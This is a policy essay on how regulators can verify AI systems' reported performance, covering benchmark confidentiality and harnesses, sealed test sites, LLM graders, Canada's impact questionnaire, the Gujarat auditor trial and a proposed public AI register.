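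An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI then argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding set-up as well as the model, while ARC Prize defended a uniform set-up as the fair way to compare models. Both arguments have merit, so the developer and assessor should agree on a harness before the test. ARC Prize may now report both kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3, labelled by harness.

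Hosting can also cause a mismatch, because a host may compress a model to save money or format its prompts wrongly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if an assessor keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match, the match is no longer independent evidence that the developer's score was right.

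Three matching scores can also mislead. Anthropic developed its Claude Opus 5 model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder suggests the company may have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Opus 5's advantage was smaller on a private set of puzzle games. Practice on the format can raise public and confidential scores together, so comparing them will not reveal it. A leak can have the same effect. ARC Prize therefore monitors the gap between public and hidden scores over time, since a shrinking gap may mean models have learned some of the hidden tasks.

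### Who sees the confidential questions?

A serious weakness of the online session is that a secret set of questions may not stay secret after its first use. If the developer hosts the model, the assessor has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can keep a copy. The developer does not receive the correct answers, but its staff or another model can often work them out.

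Buckley and colleagues say that it would be futile to try to keep data private once assessors feed it into commercial systems. They therefore want assessors to use the confidential set only in an "air-gapped" test, with no connection to the outside world, and would never let the tested copy communicate with anyone afterwards. This procedure requires much more of the developer than the online session does.

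ARC-AGI's semi-private set has been cited as an example of the air-gapped technique, but ARC Prize sends those tasks to AI companies' servers. It relies on agreements that the companies will retain no data, and it turns off web search so that a model cannot put a task into a search engine. It calls the set "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It reserves a stricter private set, which very few people can see, for its competition.

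These agreements limit which models ARC Prize can test. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on the model, which still had no published ARC-AGI-3 score in early September. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 97.7% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A private tester can refuse to test a model, but a regulator that makes a test compulsory needs either a legal right to have the questions deleted or a method that does not depend on the developer's promise.

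### One-time questions

The simplest method is to use new questions each time. Drawing each test at random from a large bank takes less work, but it protects the questions less well than it may seem. Suppose the bank contains 10,000 questions and each test uses 1,000. After five tests, a developer that kept every question would have about 41% of the bank (1 − 0.9⁵). If its system could answer those questions perfectly and 78% of the others, its expected score on the sixth test would be 87%.

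Software can generate some new questions cheaply, such as synthetic job applicants, but experts have to write others, which is expensive. The assessor also has to make each new set as difficult as the last.

ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly to replace tasks that companies' systems have already seen. Even this may be too slow. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%. Whether or not any tasks had leaked, the benchmark could no longer distinguish that model from a better one.

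Running the tests also costs money. ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but Willison reports that the two GPT-6 Astra runs cost $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with OpenAI's method. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, which saves money but means chance variation in the model's answers can affect the score.

### A sealed test site

An assessor can reuse questions safely by running the model where the questions are kept. NIST does this when it tests software that looks for hidden backdoors in AI models. Entrants submit their software in a container, a package that includes everything a program needs to run, and NIST runs it on a virtual machine with no network connection. If the software gives no answer for an item, perhaps because it ran out of time, NIST records a probability of 0.5.

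NIST has used both sealed and open tests for software that recognises activities in video. In 2019, it offered to run developers' programs on its own hardware, using hidden footage. In a separate self-reported contest, participants run their systems on their own machines and submit the outputs for scoring. This contest is easier to enter, but the 2024 edition used the same test data as in 2022 and 2023 (NIST, 2024), so returning participants had plenty of time to study the videos.

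A sealed test is no longer strictly at arm's length, because the developer has to hand over a working copy of its system. The assessor needs enough computing power to run the copy and enough security to protect it from theft. A small credit-scoring model poses few difficulties, but a large chatbot may need a lot of specialised hardware. If the chatbot relies on web search or outside databases, the offline version will also differ from the product.

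Entrants can also learn about hidden questions from their scores. An entrant that changes one answer and sees its score rise learns that the new answer is right. With enough attempts, it can tune its system to questions it has never seen. The risk was real in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. ARC Prize therefore showed teams their scores on only the semi-private set of questions during the competition. It reported scores on the private set once, after the competition closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they received their private scores, a condition that most commercial developers would refuse. A regulator could also report private scores only once, but without requiring publication.

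### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Before the test, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the testing software and the model, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The developer and the assessor each check that the software is the agreed version. The developer then sends its model and the assessor sends its questions, both encrypted. Only the score leaves the protected area, so in principle neither side sees what the other sent.

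However, both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. Someone also has to inspect the testing software, because a program with a valid signature could still leak the questions by writing them to an open log. A large model needs many processors, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

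A developer can also use a cryptographic proof, which does not need a special processor. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the questions and produces a proof that a model with those weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would help with Tool C, because the developer could not prove a score of 92% for a model and set-up that had scored 80%. The proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the answers, so it would not help with Tool B. The developer runs the test itself, so it sees the questions.

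Producing a proof takes many times more computation than running the model, so for now the method is easier to justify for a small lending model than for a large language model. Both fingerprints and proofs identify only the model in the test, so the developer would also have to provide them for its live service to show that customers get the same model.

### NIST's new testing programme

NIST is building a more general site for testing models on data that their developers can't see. NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, with testing due to begin in August. Participation is voluntary. Developers submit models, and organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task. A hospital, for example, could learn how well leading models read its scans without releasing them to the models' developers.

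Any model can enter if it works with NIST's interface and its developer accepts the participation agreement. NIST protects models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publishes each model's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. NIST plans to expand from three tests to hundreds and to automate the whole process, but its road map sets no dates (NIST, 2026).

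By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered only one unnamed example model. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Task | Items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities that an image shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, by always answering one third for each |
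| Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct, given an image of DNA data | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50, by tossing a coin |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | Depends on how the test weights missed events and false alarms |

The last column is calculated from the scoring formulas and is not part of NIST's results. For quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), the model gives three probabilities. The scorer subtracts the correct value from each, squares the three differences and averages them. If the correct answer is certainly "one dot", a model that always answers one third for each has an error of (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or about 0.22. If the correct answer is uncertain, its error is lower. The example model therefore did worse than a system that ignored the images,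 and on the genetic task it did worse than a coin toss.

These results show that the scoring process works, but they aren't evidence about commercial products. They also show why a register should print a simple baseline beside each score. Without one, a reader can't tell that an error of 0.27 is worse than a blind guess, which gets 0.22. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns that results may not carry over to new data or tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. The three tasks measure skill, so a regulator would need to add its own tests for properties such as bias.

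### When a language model grades the answers

NIST's three tasks have definite answers that a formula can score. Free-text answers, such as a chatbot's medical advice, may need another language model to grade them. Experts first write a rubric that defines the possible grades and what an answer needs for each. The grading model then receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and returns a grade.

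Suppose experts check a random sample of 200 grades by marking the same answers without seeing what the model decided:

| | Model passes the answer | Model fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass the answer | 144 | 6 |
| Experts fail the answer | 14 | 36 |

The model and the experts agree on 180 answers, or 90%, but two graders with these pass rates would agree on about 65% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, gives (0.90 − 0.645) ÷ (1 − 0.645) ≈ 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model also passed 14 of the 50 answers that the experts failed, or 28%, which is more worrying for medical safety.

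The sample can also correct the final score. Suppose the grading model passes 80% of another 5,000 answers. In the sample it passed 79% and the experts passed 75%, so its pass rate was four points too high. Subtracting those four points gives 76%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. The experts' 200 marks alone would give 75% with a margin of six points, so the grading model has added some information. The uncorrected score of 80% would have a margin of only 1.1 points, but that margin leaves out the model's errors. This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that the International Network suggests for automatic graders. The Network also suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how far they agree.

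The experts may also disagree with each other. If two doctors give the same grade only 85% of the time, the assessor cannot sensibly demand 95% agreement from a grading model, and may need to rewrite the rubric first. The assessor also has to record which version of the grading model it used and repeat the check after each update, because an update may change a product's score even if the product is the same.

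An assessor that uses a commercial grading model in an arm's-length test sends the confidential questions and the rubric to the company that hosts the model. That company may be the developer under test or a competitor. The assessor can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it has to check that the model grades well enough.

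## When can a developer's self-assessment be believed?

Independent tests need staff, computers and new questions, so a regulator that oversees thousands of systems will probably test some of them and rely on developers' own reports for the rest. How far it can trust those reports depends partly on what it asks developers to provide.

Self-assessments take three main forms. A scored questionnaire has set questions about a system and a formula that turns the answers into a rating. In a prescribed test, the developer runs a standardised measure on its own system and reports the result. The COMPL-AI team meant companies to use its benchmarks this way. A declaration of compliance is a signed statement that the system meets the rules. EU law accepts one for many high-risk systems.

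An outsider can often catch a false test result by running the test again. Questionnaires are harder to check because they mix facts, such as whether a system uses personal information, with judgements, such as how easily someone could reverse the effects of a wrong decision. An outsider can check almost nothing in a bare declaration without the documents behind it.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

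Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a new system that makes decisions about people or businesses, or helps officials make them. The department, which deploys the system and sometimes also develops it, fills in an online questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, then publishes the final results.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points (62 or more), the software reduces its risk points by 15%. The software then divides the risk points by 169, and the resulting percentage determines the system's impact level.

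The level determines what the department has to do next. These were some of the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Impact level | Share of risk points | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
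| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person decides | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The level still affects the type of peer review and how closely people must be involved in decisions.

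Suppose a system has 49 out of 169 risk points, or 29%. This puts it at Level II, which requires a peer review. If the department also claims 62 safeguard points, the software reduces the 49 points to 41.65, or just under 25%. The system then drops to Level I, and nobody outside the department has to review it.

A department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I avoids peer review. This is a weakness in the design, because the peer reviewers are the people who would catch a wrong answer. *Complete the review checklist*, a form on the government's collaboration site GCcollab, has them consider whether the department answered accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any errors would change the impact level.

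The rule for unknown answers has a similar flaw. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that never checked whether people could exploit its system may therefore get a better rating than one that checked and found that they could. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would encourage departments to find out.

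A low rating can be correct. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work show 30 risk points, 29 safeguard points and an impact level of I. The department said that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. This may justify the low rating, but readers have only the department's account of how the system works.

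### Is the questionnaire accurate, and do departments use it?

No published study appears to have compared a sample of completed assessments with the systems they describe. The nearest evidence is a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), in which 38 university students worked in small teams to assess an imaginary video chatbot. Each team used a questionnaire from Canada, Microsoft or a US federal council. Several students who used Canada's version could not understand or interpret its scores. One noticed that many safeguard questions were only about whether a procedure existed, so any in-house procedure would count. A student who used Microsoft's version thought the answers could vary a lot depending on who filled it in and when.

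The exercise led half of the students to change their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and some raised risks that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses. The students knew little about their invented product, so the study can't show how accurately a real department would answer. But it suggests that a questionnaire can help a conscientious team find problems, even when the score is poor evidence for anyone else.

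Departments were slow to publish assessments. In February 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that only one department, the Treasury Board itself, had submitted an assessment. By April 2024 the public list had 18 entries, although researchers had found hundreds of federal uses of AI, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Later that year, World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

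The government says the directive covers only systems that directly affect individuals or businesses, and that many federal systems do not. This is plausible. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the federal AI register that the government published in November 2025, and found that departments used 86% of them internally. But an internal tool still falls under the directive if it helps an official decide someone's claim, so outsiders can't tell from these totals how many departments skipped a required assessment, and skipping it is the easiest way to avoid a bad score.

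The immigration department (IRCC) has a better record than most. Its *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing, states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it had a perfect compliance score in a government management review. Neither fact shows that its self-assessment answers were accurate, unless the reviewers compared them with the systems.

### Britain's abandoned tool

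Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology designed a questionnaire called AI Management Essentials for companies that develop or use AI. It covered a company's management processes, such as those for handling risk and bias, and did not assess the AI products themselves. A company could therefore do well on it while selling a bad product.

DSIT consulted on a draft self-assessment tool from November 2024 to January 2025 and considered making it compulsory for companies that sell AI to the government. Most of the 65 respondents liked the draft, but some pointed out that the government would need a way to audit the answers. Companies that bought their AI said they would struggle to answer questions about the supplier's training data or internal processes, which they often couldn't see.

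DSIT announced in February 2026 that it would not publish its AI Management Essentials tool or require it in procurement (*Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, 2026). It plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. The tool never came into general use, so there is no record of how truthfully companies would have answered its questions.

### The case for leaving assessment to companies

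BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* sets out the software industry's case for self-assessment in more detail. BSA argues that internal assessments keep trade secrets and personal data inside the company, while an outside auditor may have weak security. It says internal assessments also cost less because existing staff can do them, which matters most to small firms, and that a company's own engineers may understand the product better than an outside auditor. BSA adds that AI auditing lacks agreed standards, proper supervision of auditors and enough qualified people, and that regulators can still request a company's assessments during an investigation.

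The concern about secrets is legitimate, but it applies mainly to audits that need code or internal data. An independent test can check a reported score without either.

Self-assessment may well be cheaper than an outside audit, but it still favours companies with compliance departments, which weakens the argument that it helps small firms. Respondents to the British consultation disagreed about whether small firms could manage even a self-assessment questionnaire. Some said that small firms lacked the time, money and specialist knowledge to complete it and to introduce the practices needed for a good score. Most respondents accepted that requiring it in procurement could put small firms at a disadvantage.

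BSA is probably right that staff know their own product best. It quotes NTIA's conclusion that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. However, this concerns skill rather than honesty, and engineers who know where a system fails can leave the tests that reveal those failures out of the report.

The power to request assessments during an investigation helps only if regulators open one, and they usually need some reason to do so. A rejected job applicant seldom knows that software misjudged her, and if nobody complains, a false assessment may stay in the company's files for years.

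Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting weak safety work as proof that a product is safe. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They support this mainly by comparing AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and do not measure how often this happens. They are nearly as critical of outside audits when industry runs them or writes the standards.

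Both sides of the debate over AI audits use financial accounting as a model. BSA points to the American board that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies, and wants governments to wait for international standards before requiring AI audits. Manheim and colleagues want a standards board for AI audits now. Neither argument gives regulators much reason to trust unchecked self-reports in the meantime.

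Das and colleagues provide some evidence of how reports can mislead without making false statements. Entries in Canada's AI register described what the tools could do, but tended to leave out the training staff needed, the judgements they made and how they handled uncertainty. The entries made the systems seem reliable and gave readers little that would help them challenge a decision. Because Das and colleagues did not audit the systems, they can't say how many were unreliable.

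### When does a false report pay?

A company that cares only about money will submit a false report if

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a false score would bring the developer of a hiring tool an extra $1 million, and the regulator has a 5% chance of detecting it. The penalty has to be more than $20 million to deter the developer, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty above $5 million would be enough. Confiscating the $1 million as well makes little difference when detection is unlikely. With a 5% chance, the penalty would still have to exceed $19 million.

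A developer's chance of being penalised for a false report is usually much lower than the share of systems that the regulator re-tests. If the regulator re-tests 20% of systems, exposes half of the false reports among them and penalises half of the developers responsible, the chance is 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Large fines also have little effect on companies that can't pay them. A start-up with $3 million in assets can lose only $3 million, however large the fine. To deter it from filing a false report that would earn it $1 million, the regulator would need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it, or a different kind of penalty, such as a ban on selling the product.

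Records help because they give the regulator more time to catch a false report. If the regulator has a 5% chance of catching the report each year and can check it for five years, the chance of catching it at some point is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The penalty then needs to be only a little over $4.4 million.

Two runs of the same test can give different scores, so penalties this large could ruin an honest developer by chance. Suppose the regulator re-tests 1,000 honest developers and treats a score as false if it exceeds the regulator's own by more than the 95% margin of error. It would wrongly accuse about 25 of them. The penalty should therefore depend on what the developer's records show, not on the mismatch alone.

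The formula also leaves out reputation, conscience and honest mistakes. A penalty for lying does little to help a developer notice an error in its own test.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting polluters pay their auditors?

The same incentives apply to outside auditors. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that broke the rules.

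Even so, plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

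- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

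The researchers also arranged repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable.

Under the new rules, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and the improvement held when researchers compared each firm's work under the two sets. The new rules had therefore changed how auditors behaved, not merely attracted more honest ones.

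About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. The new rules also did not address plants that failed to report. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit, some because they disputed that they had to.

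The results fit the formula. Under the old rules, an auditor gained repeat business by being lenient and ran little risk, because hardly anyone checked the readings. The new rules removed most of the gain and made detection much more likely. An auditor chosen and paid by the audited firm is therefore not automatically more truthful than the firm itself. The trial did not include plants that measured their own pollution, so it can't show whether firms or their auditors would lie more.

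Canada's peer reviews share some of this weakness. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions a review also selects the reviewer, who may be a paid contractor. The department has to publish the review or a summary of it, which gives the reviewer some reason to be careful, but nobody routinely repeats the work.

### Four conditions for a credible self-report

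Gujarat's repeat visits worked because auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants, in the same places, with the same methods. A self-assessment of an AI system needs a similarly fixed method, or the developer can mislead the regulator without lying. Suppose a tool's true accuracy is 80%, and the developer may choose its own 500 test items. If it runs ten tests on different random items and reports only the best score, that score will be about 83% on average. A standardised measure would stop the developer from choosing its own items, but the regulator should also require the developer to report every run.

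The developer also has to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. It could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of these records when it reports the score, so that the regulator can detect any later changes.

After the reports come in, the regulator should randomly select systems to re-test and pay the tester itself. The sample has to include systems with good scores and low risk ratings, since those are the results a dishonest developer would invent. Canada could do this by sending a random sample of its Level I assessments to peer reviewers. Its directive already requires departments that use suppliers' software to secure the government's right to test the software and bring in outside auditors.

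Finally, the penalty for false statements has to be large enough to deter them, given the actual chance of detection. The same penalty should apply to developers that fail to report or can't produce their records. Otherwise, a developer that expects to fail a re-test could delete its logs and accept a smaller penalty for missing records.

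## How would measures, a public register and full audits fit together?

A regulator that plans to re-test a sample of self-assessments needs a list of systems to draw from, an agreed test for each kind of system, and auditors for the cases that look wrong. Buckley and colleagues combine all three in one scheme. Grabowicz, Perello and Zick (2023) published its first version, *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, as a response to NTIA's request for comment. A revision followed in 2025 and a third version, under a new title, in 2026.

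### The parts and who runs them

Much of the scheme depends on a system's intended use, an idea borrowed from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer tells the FDA what a medical device is for, and the rules get stricter as the risk of that use rises. In the 2025 version of the scheme, a developer likewise registers what its system is for and may not advertise it for anything else. If the system might affect important decisions about people, the developer has to register it. If it is for a high-risk use such as hiring, the developer also has to report test results.

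The 2026 version has these main parts:

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Give each AI system one label that works in every register | A global technical foundation, common to all countries |
| Data model | Sets the fields and format of each record, so that registers can exchange them | The same foundation |
| Catalogue of measures | Lists the standardised measures for each intended use | Regulators |
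| Assessment programmes | Apply those measures to particular systems | Developers for self-assessments; a national AI office, or a body it appoints, for automated ones |
| AI card | Reports one system's inputs and results in a fixed layout | The developer fills it in and the office publishes it |
| Certificate | Confirms one claim about a system after an automated assessment | The national AI office |
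| AI register | Stores the cards and certificates and shows them to the public | The national AI office |

The 2025 version describes the cards in the most detail. Each card would list every input the system uses, in a standard vocabulary for that use. If one developer calls an input "postcode" and another calls it "home area", both would list it under the same name, so a reader could compare how much each system relies on it. The register could also show results as percentiles, so a college choosing software to predict which students need help could see, for example, that a product is in the top 5% for accuracy.

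Certificates would be voluntary. Grabowicz and colleagues give two examples. One certifies that 93% of a language model's scientific references are accurate, and the other that a hate-speech filter ranks in the top 12% of its field for equal treatment of groups. The first gives buyers an accuracy rate, but the second only compares the filter with its competitors. If every filter in the register treats some groups badly, the least bad ones will still earn the certificate.

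Full audits would cover the whole life of a system, including its training. Developers of high-risk systems would keep the code, data, settings and random seeds they used, so that an auditor could rebuild the model. The office would publish only a summary of each audit.

Some of the duties could be heavier than they look. The 2025 version would require every deployment to be registered, down to a single shop, so a hiring tool used by 2,000 employers would need 2,000 entries. The text is also inconsistent about which systems must be registered. One passage exempts minimal-risk systems, but another requires registration for all commercial systems, which would include every photo filter on sale.

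### From one federal office to many registers

The 2023 version proposed that the United States create a new federal office, a public registry and automated audits that would lead to certificates. It argued for light regulation and opposed compulsory licences to develop AI, because these would mainly hold back academics, open-source programmers and small firms. But it also proposed that the government approve AI systems before sale, as the FDA approves medicines. These positions are compatible because a laboratory could build whatever it liked and would need approval only to sell it. How light the regulation would be depends on what approval requires. A medicine needs trials, whereas in the 2025 version a developer could mostly get approval by registering.

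The 2025 revision applied the plan to any country and compared it closely with the EU AI Act. It set out three levels of examination: compulsory self-assessment, automated audits run jointly by the registry and the developer, and rare external audits. It also proposed treating general-purpose models like high-risk systems, whereas EU law handles the two separately. A model such as GPT-4 would have results for each important use, such as grading essays or detecting hate speech.

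The 2026 version shifts the emphasis from the powers of one office to the exchange of information between countries. For example, if a developer registers a hiring tool in Ireland and then sells it in Canada, the Canadian office could look up the Irish results under the same identifier and might not need to repeat the test. The two countries would have to agree on how to record scores, but not on what score is good enough. This aim is more modest than a common law, and probably more realistic.

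A public register still requires agreement on what counts as the same system. If a tool keeps its identifier through every update, the register will show old results for a product that has changed. If each update gets a new identifier, the register will fill with untested versions. Countries also record different facts about people. American employers routinely collect data on race, while French law tightly restricts it, so an American impact ratio by race may have no French counterpart.

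### Three hiring systems side by side

Buckley and colleagues illustrate the register with three hiring systems that are about equally accurate but differ in how unequally they treat groups and in how much they rely on postcode. Here is a comparison of the same kind with invented figures, from a test that ran every tool on the same applicant profiles:

| | Tool P | Tool Q | Tool R |
|---|---|---|---|
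| Accuracy | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Average effect of postcode on an applicant's score | 1 point | 2 points | 7 points |

The other two cards make it unlikely that the gap between groups in Tool R's results is unavoidable in an accurate tool, which a reader could not tell from Tool R's card alone. An auditor looking for the cause could start with postcode, since Tool R relies on it far more than the other tools do.

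At the last step of a US discrimination case, the plaintiff has to propose a less discriminatory alternative to the employer's tool. A rejected applicant who sues could name Tools P and Q.

A court would want to know more than the cards can show, so Buckley and colleagues go too far in concluding that one of their three systems, labelled A764, would be illegal. Tool P may be as accurate as Tool R on the test profiles but worse at picking, say, night-shift nurses for a particular hospital. It may also cost far more. Under the federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the plaintiff also has to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. The register could help her here too, because an employer that had seen the comparison could hardly say that it knew of no other tool.

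The register would also leave out human recruiters, an obvious alternative. Larger US employers already send the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) yearly figures on the race and sex of their workforce. The 2025 version suggests that a register could include such measures of human decisions, but the EEOC keeps each employer's figures confidential.

The federal government has meanwhile turned against liability for unequal outcomes. In an April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump argued that such liability pushes employers towards racial balancing. He told all agencies to give these cases low priority, including those under Title VII. That September the EEOC ordered its field offices to close every investigation based only on unequal outcomes, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law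 firm Seyfarth.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, found the EEOC's approach unconstitutional in an opinion that covered the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the opinion did not change Title VII or end lawsuits by private plaintiffs or under state law, as the National Law Review (2026) notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*.

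If courts adopt the opinion's reasoning, plaintiffs will need better evidence. Knappenberger (2026), in the Courthouse News report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains that they would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap and offer an alternative that serves the employer equally well. A register would help them show causation, because every tool would have processed the same profiles, and its accuracy figures would be some initial evidence of whether an alternative serves the employer equally well. The opinion would also limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an impact ratio cannot show intent. A plaintiff could only argue that an employer who kept the worst tool after seeing the comparison did so knowingly.

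### Which results should lead to an audit?

Under the scheme, every high-risk system undergoes the routine measures, and the office orders a detailed audit only when the results look abnormal. In the 2025 version, the office can also order an audit when there is evidence of wrongdoing from other sources, or when a system is randomly selected from the high-risk systems that many people use.

Doctors screen patients in much the same way, with a cheap test for everyone and an expensive one for those whose first result is worrying. How well it works depends on the base rate, which is the share of systems that really are bad, and on two error rates. Suppose that a regulator oversees 1,000 systems, and that the routine measures flag 80% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10% of the acceptable ones. The table shows the result for three base rates:

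| Bad systems | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Audits needed | Audits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 2 | 99 | 107 | 893 |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 135 | 865 |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 80 | 240 | 760 |

If 50 systems are bad, the regulator catches 40 of them by auditing 135 systems instead of 1,000. The other ten stay on the market with unremarkable cards. Of the 135 audited systems, 95 (70%) are acceptable, so the regulator has good reason not to announce an audit until it has a result. Buyers would take the announcement as a sign of guilt, and they would usually be wrong.

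The regulator can catch more bad systems by flagging milder results. If a stricter cut-off flags 48 of the 50 bad systems but also 30% of the acceptable ones, the number of audits rises from 135 to 333, or about 25 more audits for each additional bad system caught. The extra audits may be more worthwhile for software that controls insulin pumps than for software that sorts job applications.

A card with many measures makes false alarms more common. If an acceptable system has a 5% chance of looking abnormal on each of ten unrelated measures, it has a 40% chance of looking abnormal on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The office would then have to audit about 380 of the 950 acceptable systems. It can require a more extreme result on each measure or re-test a system before ordering an audit. But the office has to choose the rule in advance, or developers will reasonably suspect that it picks its targets.

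These figures also assume that the measures cover every fault. If 20 of the 50 bad systems have only faults that no measure covers, the routine tests will flag those 20 no more often than they flag acceptable systems. The regulator would then catch 24 of the other 30 and, by chance, two of these 20, and would miss 24 in all. It could not tell this from its own records, because the missed systems would look like acceptable ones.

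Random audits are the only part of the scheme that could reveal such a failure, and a few are not enough. In the original example, 865 systems are not audited, and ten of them are bad. If the office audits 50 of the 865 at random, it has only about a 45% chance of finding a bad one. With several years of random audits, though, it could estimate how many bad systems the measures miss, and replace the measures that miss too many.

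Comparing a product with similar ones is a good way to identify "abnormal" performance when one tool is much worse than the rest, but if a whole industry has the same fault, every product looks normal. NIST's tests of face recognition found unequal accuracy across many developers' algorithms, and a rule that flagged only outliers would have missed most of them. The office therefore also needs some fixed limits, but Grabowicz and colleagues decline to say what level of performance is acceptable.

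### Does publicity change behaviour?

If a system is acceptable, or is bad but escapes an audit, the published results would be its developer's only incentive to improve it. Grabowicz and colleagues expect this incentive to be enough in many cases, because developers would compete for good results as car makers compete for safety ratings.

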